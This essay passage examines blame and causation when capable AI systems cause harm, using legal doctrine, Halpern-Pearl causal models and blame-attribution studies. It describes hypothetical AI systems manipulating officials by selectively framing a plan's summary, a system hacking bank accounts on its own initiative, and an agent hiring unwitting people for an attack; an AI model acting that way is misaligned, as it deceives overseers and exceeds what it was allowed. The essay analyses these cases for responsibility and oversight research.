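A system can also change how a person will respond in future, so that *f* itself changes over time. Mitelut and co-authors argue in *Position* (2024) that even a truthful system that does what people want can reduce their agency in this way. In the earlier essay, Mitelut imagines asking a system to solve cancer. The system might shift people's views about how much surveillance or risky experimentation is acceptable, until they welcomed a solution they would once have refused. They would feel in control throughout, but would struggle to tell whether they accepted the solution because it was good or because the system had changed their idea of what was good.

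This can happen without the system intending it. Suppose a woman lets an assistant plan her meals, then her evenings and then her friendships. Every suggestion suits her, but after ten years she can no longer say what she likes. If the same happened to a whole society, it would be a form of what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

Some readers replied that a truly aligned system would leave people's intentions alone. Mitelut answers that these intentions come largely from society, so any technology that changes society will also change them. This is convincing, but it means that a change in what people want is not always a loss. A teacher who gives a bored pupil a love of chemistry changes what he wants and gives him more to choose from, whereas the woman with the assistant has become less able to choose.

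Mitelut and co-authors therefore want designers to protect people's long-term agency as a separate goal, by assessing how a system will affect what people can later choose and pursue. They expect AI systems to do more and more of this assessment. That is risky because a system that had already changed people's wishes would be assessing its own effects, and those people might no longer want to object.

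### People as unwitting instruments

Criminal law has long dealt with people who carry out someone else's plan without knowing it. In the sixteenth-century English case of Saunders and Archer, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent and treat the person who used her as if he had committed the crime himself.

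Krook thinks AI systems could soon use people in this way. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for errands, such as bringing a Pepsi to a man in Barcelona. Krook imagines an AI agent that plans a terrorist attack and hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the location of a major sporting event and buy tickets to it. Each errand is legal, and a person who did only one would not know about the attack. That person would be an innocent agent, but someone who suspected a plot and avoided asking might not be.

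The doctrine normally assigns guilt to whoever made the plan. This works if a person told the AI to plan the attack. But suppose a user asks an AI agent only to make a lot of money, and it hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The law cannot convict the machine, and neither the user nor the developer intended the crime. Krook would fill this gap by making users, hired workers and developers liable in more cases.

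The case of Saunders's wife also shows that a steered person can still be present. Nobody overrode her mind, and handing over the apple was her own decision. She is innocent because she did not know it was poisoned. People can therefore make their own decisions, as Nesov says, without being responsible for everything another agent uses those decisions to bring about.

By contrast, someone who is persuaded without being deceived is not an innocent agent, because he knows what he is trying to do. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it called the plan "very wise". He set out with a crossbow, and police arrested him before he reached her. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he did it. Chail was mentally ill, which may have reduced his blame, but he knew he was trying to kill the Queen.

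### What the three officials saw

Suppose that the power authority's system wrote the only summary of its plan that the officials read. It could have written many accurate versions, including one that began with the hospitals' need for backup power. It chose one that began with lower bills and mentioned the hospitals only in an appendix, because it predicted that officials who read that version would sign the plan.

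The officials still made their own decisions. They had reasons for signing, and any of them could have read the appendix. Like Saunders's wife, they did not know what harm they were passing on, but while she had no reason to suspect the apple, they knew that nobody at the authority understood the plan and that the system describing it had also proposed it. They were more like someone who gives a child an apple from a stranger after hearing that nobody knows what is in it.

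How far the system's steering excuses the three officials depends on how much difference it made. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates how often a model uses manipulative techniques from whether those techniques work. If nine in ten comparable officials would have signed any accurate summary, the system still tried to manipulate these three, but that hardly excuses them. If only one in ten would have signed a neutral summary, they have a partial excuse, and more of the blame may fall on the system or its developer.

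The authority's rules also made steering easier, because a plan needed a signature from only one of the three officials. Suppose each official, deciding independently, has a 10 per cent chance of signing after a neutral summary and a 50 per cent chance after the one the system chose. The steering then raises the plan's chance of approval from 27 per cent to 88 per cent. If the plan had needed all three signatures, its chance would have risen from 0.1 per cent to only 12.5 per cent.

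The officials could have protected themselves by asking someone else to write the case against the plan. A system that predicted them well might have worded its summary so that this never occurred to them. But the authority's decision to let the system describe its own plans came before any summary. Unless the system also steered that decision, the authority cannot use the summary as an excuse for it.

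## Whether a machine's choice breaks the causal link to people

People can be to blame for an outcome only if they helped to cause it. The power authority asked its system for lower costs and fewer outages. The system chose a plan, and a year after the request, people died when a hospital lost power. If the system's choice broke the causal link, the people who acted before it did not help to cause the deaths, however careless they were. The officials might also argue that they caused nothing, since the plan would have gone ahead even if any one of them had refused to sign it. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied both arguments, mostly through cases about guns, fires and poison.

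### The but-for test

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, running the light is a but-for cause, because the cyclist would otherwise have crossed safely. If the driver's licence had also expired, that would not be a but-for cause, because the driver would have hit the cyclist even with a valid licence.

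The test fails when two things happen and either alone would have been enough to cause the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two contractors who each fail to deliver essential building supplies on time. Each can say that the work would have been late anyway, so by this test neither caused the delay. The three officials can say the same about their signatures.

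It also fails when one cause produces the outcome before another can. Suppose one attacker gives a man a lethal dose of poison, and a second stabs him to death before the poison takes effect. The stabbing killed him, although he would have died without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

People often have several reasons for a decision, so an adviser can contribute to it even if nobody can show that the person would otherwise have decided differently. The system's summary may therefore have helped cause the officials to sign, even if they would probably also have signed a more neutral summary.

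In other cases the test counts too many things as causes. If a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder, the murder would not have happened but for the doctor. The hospital deaths also would not have happened but for the invention of the transistor.

Under one alternative, which the legal scholar Richard Wright calls the NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. One official's signature, the faulty plan and the rule that one signature is enough were together sufficient for the outage. Without the signature, the rest of that set would not have been sufficient, so each signature counts as a cause. Critics reply that the test relies on generalisations about what leads to what, and that few reliable ones exist for human decisions. This is less of a problem when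 a machine takes the next step, because engineers can often rerun it.

### Later free acts

The NESS test solves the problem of the contractors but still counts far too many things as causes. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the best-known way of limiting them. In their view, an earlier contributor is no longer the cause of a harm if someone later brings it about by a free and deliberate act, which lawyers call an intervening act, or if the harm results from a highly abnormal event.

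In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Honoré describes a person who wrongly blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would attribute the injury to the passer-by. Honoré thinks that limiting causes in this way helps people see their successes and failures as their own. Otherwise a student who passed an exam would have to share the achievement equally with every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible.

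The system's choice of a plan resembles the passer-by's act in some ways. It came after the authority's request, and nobody told the system which hospital to put at risk. But an act can break the causal link only to what came before it. The officials signed after the system had chosen its plan, so that choice cannot clear them. At most it could clear the developer and the people at the authority who set the goal.

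The officials' signatures do not break the causal link between the system and the deaths, because the officials did not know that the plan would cut off a hospital, let alone intend it. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, mentions that AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go, needed a person to place its stones on the board. That person placed each stone freely and deliberately, but AlphaGo still chose the moves. The officials had more power than the person placing the stones, since refusing was part of their job, but they may have understood the plan no better than a beginner would understand AlphaGo's moves.

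It also matters whether the system intended the outage. The passer-by wanted the walker in the water. If the system made a mistake, a closer comparison is a case in which a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a hospital then treats the pedestrian wrongly. On Hart and Honoré's view, whether the driver caused the further injury depends on how abnormal the treatment was. A flaw in a plan that nobody could check is not very abnormal.

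People who acted earlier may still be responsible for a harm even when a later actor intended it. A man who hires a burglar cannot say that the burglar's free choice broke the causal link, nor can a night watchman who falls asleep, since his job was to keep burglars out. But a family that hires a builder to mend the roof has not caused the murder he commits on the way home. The power authority asked the system to choose how to run the grid and had a duty to protect the people who depended on it, so a dangerous plan was the kind of choice the authority had to guard against.

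A final difference is that the passer-by can answer for what he did. If an owner lets a dog off the lead and it bites a child, the dog acted after the owner and may well have meant to bite, but people still hold the owner responsible. Honoré's reason for the doctrine explains this, since there is little point in attributing an act solely to a later agent who cannot answer for it. A machine that is not a moral agent therefore cannot break the causal link, however clever its choice was. If the machine is a moral agent, it might break the link for a developer that had taken proper care, for example by hiding a danger that the machine had foreseen.

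Critics think talk of broken causal links hides a decision about who should pay. In the case of the injured pedestrian, they would ask directly whether the hospital should bear the risk of its mistakes. This approach extends easily to machines. A machine has no money and loses nothing in a lawsuit, so the question becomes which people should bear the risk of its choices.

English lawyers have reached a similar result. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement on non-deliberate harms drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts. The law firm Freshfields summarises it in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A knife manufacturer is not usually liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. The taskforce thinks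 the same will usually be true when a criminal misuses an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or its developer or deployer should have prevented the misuse.

When an AI system acts autonomously, however, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer will be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. So a machine's choice does not break the causal link the way a person's choice tends to. Part of the reason is that AI systems are not legal persons, so if it did, there might be nobody to sue. That is a good reason to hold people liable, but it is not evidence about what caused the harm.

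Much will depend on how broadly courts describe "acts of that kind". Anyone could have foreseen that the plan might leave some essential building without power, even though nobody could have foreseen this particular outage. The canal case raises the same problem, since it is unclear whether being pushed in is a different risk from falling in. A narrow description would make it easiest for developers to escape liability for the most capable systems, whose particular acts are the hardest to predict. The broad description avoids this and fits what the authority knew.

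### Actual causes

The doctrine of intervening acts does not help with the three officials, because their signatures did not follow from one another. *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, gives a definition of causation that can handle such cases. It starts with a model that lists the relevant facts as variables and has an equation for how each depends on the others. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be 1 if the first, second and third officials sign and 0 if they refuse, and let *P* be 1 if the plan goes ahead. Because any one signature is enough, *P* = max(*A*, *B*, *C*). To find out what would have happened if the first official had refused, one sets *A* to 0 and leaves *B* and *C* at 1. *P* is still 1, so the plan would have gone ahead anyway.

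In simplified form, something is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. It happened, and so did the outcome.
2. Other facts can be fixed, at their real values or at different ones, so that the outcome depends on it.
3. It contains nothing superfluous. Signing the plan while sneezing is not a cause, because signing was enough.

Each of the three officials' signatures is an actual cause, because the plan would have depended on that signature if the other two officials had refused to sign.

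The condition about fixing other facts would count too many things as causes without a further restriction. Halpern (2014) illustrates this in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Billy's throw, so the unrestricted condition would count his throw as a cause even though he did not break the bottle.

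Halpern and Pearl therefore require that a supposed cause still produce the outcome when the steps between the two are reset to what actually happened. If Suzy does not throw and Billy does, but we restore the fact that his rock never hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole, so his throw was not a cause. Suzy's throw meets the requirement because her rock did hit the bottle.

This works only if the model includes whose rock hit the bottle, because a model that records only who threw treats the two children alike. Halpern accepts that two reasonable models of the same events can give different answers. He considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. Courts similarly weigh competing accounts of the same events.

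With a superhuman system, people may be unable to build a good causal model. The authority's engineers may know that the plan led to the outage but not which of its thousands of instructions mattered, or what would have happened if one had been different.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Something either is an actual cause or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, from 0 to 1. Something that is not a cause has degree 0. A cause has degree 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause.

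Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes already decides the result, so each of those voters has degree 1. In the power authority's case, two officials would have to change their minds before the third one's signature mattered, so each has degree 1/3.

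The degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on one person. It is not a share of the responsibility, so the degrees need not add up to 1. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, and if the authority had required all three signatures, each official would have had degree 1, for a total of 3. All three officials could be fully to blame even though each has degree 1/3.

A person's degree of responsibility depends on what really happened, including things they could not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person should expect given what they believed before acting. They calculate it by averaging the person's degree of responsibility across every situation the person thought possible, weighting each situation by its probability.

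Suppose an official is sure that both colleagues will sign and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the plan will do harm. Her degree of responsibility is 1/3 if the plan does harm and zero if it does not, so her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/3, or 1/30. If she were sure that both colleagues would refuse, her degree of blame would be 1/10. If she thought each of them equally likely to sign or refuse, independently of the other, it would be 7/120, or just under 6 per cent.

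People can be to blame in this sense for an outcome they did not cause. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. They all fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Under this definition, an official who never imagined that the plan could do harm would have no blame. That seems too generous, and Chockler and Halpern allow one to base blame on what a person should have believed instead of what she did believe. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the danger is well known, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have read about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. No such literature exists for a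 plan that no person can understand. If the official should have put the chance of harm at 30 per cent, her degree of blame rises from 1/30 to 1/10, but it would be hard to prove that 30 per cent was the right figure.

The small numbers do not show that the officials did little wrong. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which moral judgements have to consider. If degrees of blame settled the moral question, an authority could make its staff almost innocent by letting more of them approve each plan, even though this would make the procedure more dangerous. If there were thirty officials and any one signature was enough, an official who expected all the others to sign and saw a 10 per cent chance of harm would have a degree of blame of 1/300.

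Degrees of responsibility reflect the procedure more than the people in it. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use them to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has degree 1, the system depends on it. If each of three components has degree 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two. This tolerance is good in a hospital's power supply but bad in the approval of a dangerous plan, where a refusal is supposed to stop the plan.

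### When the system has another route

Suppose the authority had required the signature of only one official, and she gave it. Suppose also that the system already had permission to adjust individual power lines without asking anyone. If she had refused, it would have made several hundred small adjustments, each allowed, and the hospital would still have lost power.

Her consent fails the but-for test, but it is still an actual cause of the outage. The system never made the small adjustments, because it did not need to. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that she refuses, there is no plan, no set of adjustments and no outage. We did not have to change any other fact to get this result, so *k* is 0 and her consent has degree 1.

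This is three times the degree of each official in the original case, although refusing would have been useless in both. The degrees differ because the other officials signed, whereas the system never used its other route. The official is much like Frankfurt's Jones, who acts for his own reasons while Black stands ready to interfere. Black's presence makes the act unavoidable but contributes nothing to it.

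One might object that the calculation depends on an impossible case, in which the official refuses and the system does nothing, despite having another route and every reason to take it. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same worry about Billy, whose perfect aim makes it odd to imagine him throwing and missing, and they allow a modeller to rule out such combinations. The modeller must then imagine instead that the system never had another route. That is one change, so the degree of responsibility of the official's consent falls to 1/2. If the system had nine independent alternatives, it would fall to 1/10. If the model had no variable for whether alternatives existed, there would be nothing left to change, and her consent would not be a cause at all.

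A modeller can therefore give the same signature a degree of 1, 1/2, 1/10 or 0. The highest figure best describes what caused this outage, because the unused routes played no part in it. The lower figures better indicate what the official could have prevented.

These two questions have different answers most often when a system is very capable, because much of its capability lies in being able to reach a goal in many ways. A strong chess program that loses one line of attack finds another. If such a system runs a large organisation, it may be true of each clerk, engineer and manager that the result would have been the same without them. By the but-for test, none of them caused the result, and the better the system became, the fewer people would count as causes. The definition of actual cause avoids this conclusion because it depends on the route the system actually took.

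But it cannot give the official any more control. On Frankfurt's view, her lack of an alternative does not by itself excuse her. But unlike Jones, who knew what he was doing, she did not understand the plan. She is clearly to blame if she signed it carelessly, but it is harder to say that she is to blame for the deaths.

The outage did depend on earlier decisions. If the authority had not given the system this goal, or had not let it adjust the lines without approval, her refusal would have protected the hospital. Whoever granted that permission made her signature a formality. If a system may lawfully bypass a refusal, asking for consent is not a safeguard, and the people who designed the procedure are more to blame than the person who signed.

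Whether something would have happened anyway also depends on how one describes it. Every murderer could say that the victim would have died eventually. The small adjustments might have cut off the hospital on another night, when different patients were on ventilators. The official's consent would then be a but-for cause of these particular deaths, even though just as many people would have died without it. A developer who says that others would have built the same system should likewise have to show that the same people would have suffered the same harm.

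### How people assign cause and blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes, so it matters how people without legal training judge causation. Some evidence suggests that they use more than the but-for test. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the judgements better than either a simple but-for model or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer.

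*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Everyone read a story about the theft of millions of dollars from a fictional bank. In the basic version, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without it.

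The second study varied how much Brown chose. He either ordered the hacking, asked only for money, or only mentioned his political ambitions to an AI system, which then decided to seek money and influence. In the third, the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The fourth added the developer, and the fifth described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The table gives the average ratings for causing the loss.

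| Study and number recruited | What happened | Brown | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50) | Brown asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| 2 (159) | Brown orders hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | Brown asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| 3 (160) | AI orders hacking; Brown does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
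| 3 | AI asks for money; Brown chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| 4 (160) | Brown orders hacking; developer ignored a warning from its tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | AI chooses hacking; developer tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 (160) | Brown orders hacking | 88.7 | planner 51.8, tool 56.7 | – |
| 5 | AI chooses hacking | 25.0 | planner 68.7, tool 78.4 | – |

Ratings of blame mostly followed the same pattern. In the first study, the AI system's blame rating was 78.4 and Brown's was 45. In the second study, when Brown ordered the hacking, his rating was 86.7 and the system's was 47.4.

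In the basic story, Brown's request and the system's hacking both led to the theft, so a simple model would give each degree 1. But participants thought the theft would have been more likely without Brown (38.3) than without the AI system (16.1), which may help explain why they considered the system more of a cause. When Brown ordered the hacking, they thought the theft depended about equally on both but still rated him 20 points higher. They were evidently also considering who meant to do wrong. In the first study, 26 per cent of the written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent rule-breaking.

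This is close to what Hart and Honoré would expect, since they thought people look for a deliberate wrongdoer. Yet participants treated the machine's choice as weakening the link to Brown without breaking it. They thought a human's choice did much more to weaken the link to whoever made the request. Brown was still rated at 50.9 when he made a harmless request and the machine chose to hack, but the machine was rated at only 27.4 when the roles were reversed. The person who chose to hack also received more blame than the machine that did so (93.9 compared with 73.8).

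It made almost no difference whether the AI system chose only the means or the goal as well. This is surprising because, in the version where the system chose both, Brown had only talked about his plans. Participants may have cared less about the system's independence than about who decided to rob a bank. The studies cannot show which mattered more, because whoever chose the means always chose a crime.

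When the AI system chose to hack, adding the developer lowered Brown's rating as a cause from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1, and his blame from 49.7 to 36.4. The system's ratings did not change significantly. Brown's ratings fell even though the new story said he had gone grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised, which one might expect to raise them. The drops were barely statistically significant, and they come from comparing separate groups of participants. When Brown had ordered the hacking, adding the developer did not significantly change his ratings for cause or blame.

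Describing the machine as two parts had a larger effect. Brown's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although he had done the same thing. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, adding a necessary step to a chain does not reduce the degree of responsibility of earlier steps. A lawyer defending a careless user could therefore gain a lot by describing an AI system as a collection of components, and courts should be wary of this.

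Other experiments are less consistent. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2021 study by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision, which agrees with the result of swapping the roles. But in a 2025 study of mental health care by Mengxuan Helen Qiao, Sonja Belkin and Lagnado, people judged AI and human agents to be about equally causal and about equally blameworthy. The tendency to judge a person more harshly than a machine may therefore depend on the setting.

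Carro and Lagnado found that participants still held people responsible even when the machine had chosen the crime. They think this is evidence against the responsibility gap. Their results show that people look for a human culprit, but the gap concerns who deserves blame. Danaher predicted that people would look for human culprits whether or not anyone deserved blame.

The AI in these stories resembles an ordinary assistant, not a superhuman system, and any reader can understand what it did and why it was wrong. The power authority's plan was lawful, nobody there could understand it, and perhaps nobody meant any harm, so the cues that participants relied on most would be missing. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the officials understood the plan and others that no human could. The second group might blame the officials less because the officials could not have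 seen the danger, or more because they signed anyway.

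## Whether people can control a more capable mind, and what roles are left to them

A person can cause something without controlling it, as when a passenger distracts a driver and causes a crash without controlling the car. Each official's signature helped cause the outage, but the officials are to blame for the deaths only if they also had enough control over what happened. It is hard to see how anyone could control a system that plans far better than they do.

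People control some things that exceed them in strength or knowledge. A rider controls a horse that could easily throw her, and a minister runs a department full of people who know more than he does. Two philosophical accounts of control help explain how this is possible and when it no longer is.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. People have regulative control over an act if they could have done something else. They have guidance control if the act comes from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons.

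Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, discusses Keith Wyma's story of a boy riding a bicycle without training wheels for the first time. His father runs alongside with his arms around him, barely touching him but ready to hold him up. The boy could not fall, but he keeps his own balance all the way down the street. Wyma thinks the ride is the boy's own achievement because he could have wobbled and did not. Fischer thinks responsibility does not require this sort of leeway, and that the only control it requires is guidance control.

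Someone can be responsible without responding perfectly to reasons. Otherwise, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz so much that she would not stop for $100. She would stop for $1,000 or more, which makes sense. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, something would be wrong with her. If Matilda heard that her mother was badly hurt, admitted that she ought to leave, and kept dancing, she would be to blame because she recognized the reason and failed to act on it. This holds as long as she responds to a sensible range of other reasons, including some moral ones.

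The way a person decides must also be their own. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and accepting that others may fairly blame them for the effects. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict how the coin will land, but chose to rely on it and so cannot blame it for the result.

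Critics object that this condition excuses anyone who refuses to see themselves as responsible. An official who sincerely believed that the computer decides and she only signs would escape blame because of that belief. It seems better to say she should have known what her signature was for.

The three officials probably had guidance control when they signed the plan, since they would presumably have refused if it had doubled everyone's electricity bill. But they could not tell whether the plan endangered a hospital, so their actions did not depend on it. They were like a driver with a blacked-out windscreen who can respond to reasons, such as a passenger's shout to turn, but not to the road itself.

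### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply guidance control to people and machines working together. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, which many governments wanted to keep under "meaningful human control" without having settled what that meant. A person who merely presses a button when a light comes on does not provide such control. They propose two necessary conditions for it.

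The tracking condition is that the system would behave differently if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that matter to those reasons, were different. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, a system might protect hospitals for years only because they tend to use a lot of electricity, and then cut off power to a small one.

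The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that officers will answer for its use, while the officers accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because the programmers have only the required understanding and the officers have only the required awareness of their responsibility.

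Tracing is the condition that clearly fails when no one can follow a system's plan. The power authority's engineers did understand that the plan could contain hidden dangers, but someone who presses an unmarked button in a control room understands that much. Tracing is meant to ensure that a person can prevent harm, and a vague warning does little to help them do so. Nobody needs to follow every step, however. Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for most of what they know about their aircraft. If someone at the authority had known that the plan could raise prices but could never cut off a hospital, that might have been enough.

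A superhuman system could in principle meet the tracking condition, since it might respond to people's reasons better than people do. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. Engineers can test this in simple cases, such as by comparing the system's plans for a hospital with its plans for an empty warehouse. They cannot test it this way on problems too difficult for them to judge, which are the ones they need the system for.

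Even perfect tracking would not be enough to give people control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system without tracing to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to their own. People served by a benevolent machine would be more like a child with a wise guardian. The guardian's decisions follow the child's interests as they change, but the child controls nothing and is not responsible for how the guardian invests the money. By contrast, a landowner whose steward understands the accounts far better still controls what the estate is for, because the steward carries out the landowner's decisions.

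Tracking therefore gives people control only if the system responds to what they decide, not just to what is good for them. The landowner may still not be to blame for a fraud he could not have found, unless he should have hired an auditor.

Control in this sense also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may fully control it, which is why he is guilty.

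### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think philosophers should worry less about missing blame and more about missing control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, even argue that a responsibility gap is impossible:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but there is no one to blame.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
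3. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, there is someone to blame, and there is no gap.

This argument refutes the claim that blame is fitting, but someone who says only that blame *seems* fitting can accept every step. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say it seems fitting because people imagine how much blame a human would deserve for the same act, as Sparrow does when he compares an autonomous aircraft to a pilot. If the machine is not a moral agent, they say, a small child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

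They define a control gap as a case in which an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he starts the car, even if he gets home safely. A careful driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her may not have one. The main advantage of the idea is that people could look for a control gap on the day the authority first uses the system, whereas they notice a responsibility gap after the harm.

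Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the duty to close these gaps falls on "enablers", such as designers, managers and regulators. When bad management leaves workers unable to do their jobs properly, the workers have an excuse and the managers are to blame.

Enablers can close a control gap by improving the agent's control or by reducing how much control it needs. A machine has more control if it becomes a moral agent or if people can correct it in time. It needs less control if its failures do less damage, for example because hospitals have generators. Reducing the damage is usually more promising with a superhuman system, since a generator works whether or not anyone understands why the power went off, but someone has to think of the danger first. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that a control gap exists when the risk to others is morally unacceptable. People may be unable to estimate the risk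 of a plan they cannot follow, and then they would not know whether they had closed the gap.

### Setting goals

People seem most likely to keep the role of deciding what a system should try to achieve. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from distal ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car could respond correctly to every junction and pedestrian and still fail to meet its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Whoever sets a system's goals supplies distal reasons and leaves the proximal ones to the system.

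People can have a great deal of control by choosing the goals and leaving the work to a more capable mind. A shipowner in the age of sail chose the cargo and the destination and left the sailing to the captain. He was to blame if he sent the ship out in hurricane season, but not if the captain made a mistake in a calm sea.

The captain, however, knew many things the owner never had to tell him. Baum and colleagues point out that human employees learn what matters from their training and their colleagues, and that a manager can ask them whether they see why something is important. Neither method works reliably with an AI agent, so people have to state what they would normally leave unsaid. The power authority asked for lower costs and fewer outages, but didn't specify that an outage at a hospital is worse than one at a car park, which a newly hired engineer would have known. The people who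 set the goal are responsible for leaving this out, or for not checking whether the system would take it into account.

A more capable system may need fewer instructions, because it can work out what people meant. This makes omissions from the instructions less dangerous but harder to notice, since a goal that leaves out something important may work well a hundred times before it fails.

### Approving plans

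Someone who approves a plan can decide whether it goes ahead, but has little control over its contents. Medsker and Virmani say in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that for approval to be genuine, the approver must have information about why the system proposes an action and whether anyone could reverse it, enough time to consider that information, and the authority to refuse in a way the system cannot ignore. They say most current arrangements provide "a checkbox" instead.

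More time would not help much with a plan that no human can understand. The person approving it can decide only whether to trust the system, but that is still a real decision. She can ask how the system's earlier plans turned out, who would suffer if this one failed, and whether the old arrangement would still be available. She is responsible for accepting the risk, and for asking too little about it if she did, but not for a flaw she could not have uncovered by asking.

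People in this position may not feel responsible at all. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) describes how relying too much on a machine can create a "moral buffer" between people and their own decisions. Khomkhunsorn considers this a more serious problem than a shortage of people to blame. It is also a more practical one, because an official who feels the outcome has nothing to do with her is less likely to ask about the hospitals.

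### Supervising

A supervisor watches the system work and tries to catch its mistakes, but may not react in time. Coeckelbergh notes that autopilots fly large aircraft almost all the time, and that pilots cannot always intervene quickly enough when something goes wrong (*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, 2019). A supervisor's attention can also lapse, because people who watch a reliable machine for months become used to its oddities.

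A third obstacle would remain even for a tireless supervisor with plenty of time. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a change to the grid is safe, and gets 98 per cent of them right. Its supervisor would get 80 per cent right on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. She would be right in 16 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, but wrong in 196 of the 980 where it is right. When they disagree, she is therefore right only 16 times out of 212, or about 8 per cent of the time. If she overruled the system whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 98 to 80 per cent. If the system were right 99.9 per cent of the time, she would be right in only about one disagreement in 250.

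A supervisor can notice most of a better system's mistakes and still be unable to correct them, because she cannot tell them apart from her own mistakes. But she can be useful in other ways. If she could settle each doubtful case by calling the hospital, it would be worth making 212 calls to catch 16 dangerous mistakes. The power to delay a change while she investigates is more important than the power to overrule it. She may also know something that the system doesn't, for example that a hospital's generator is broken.

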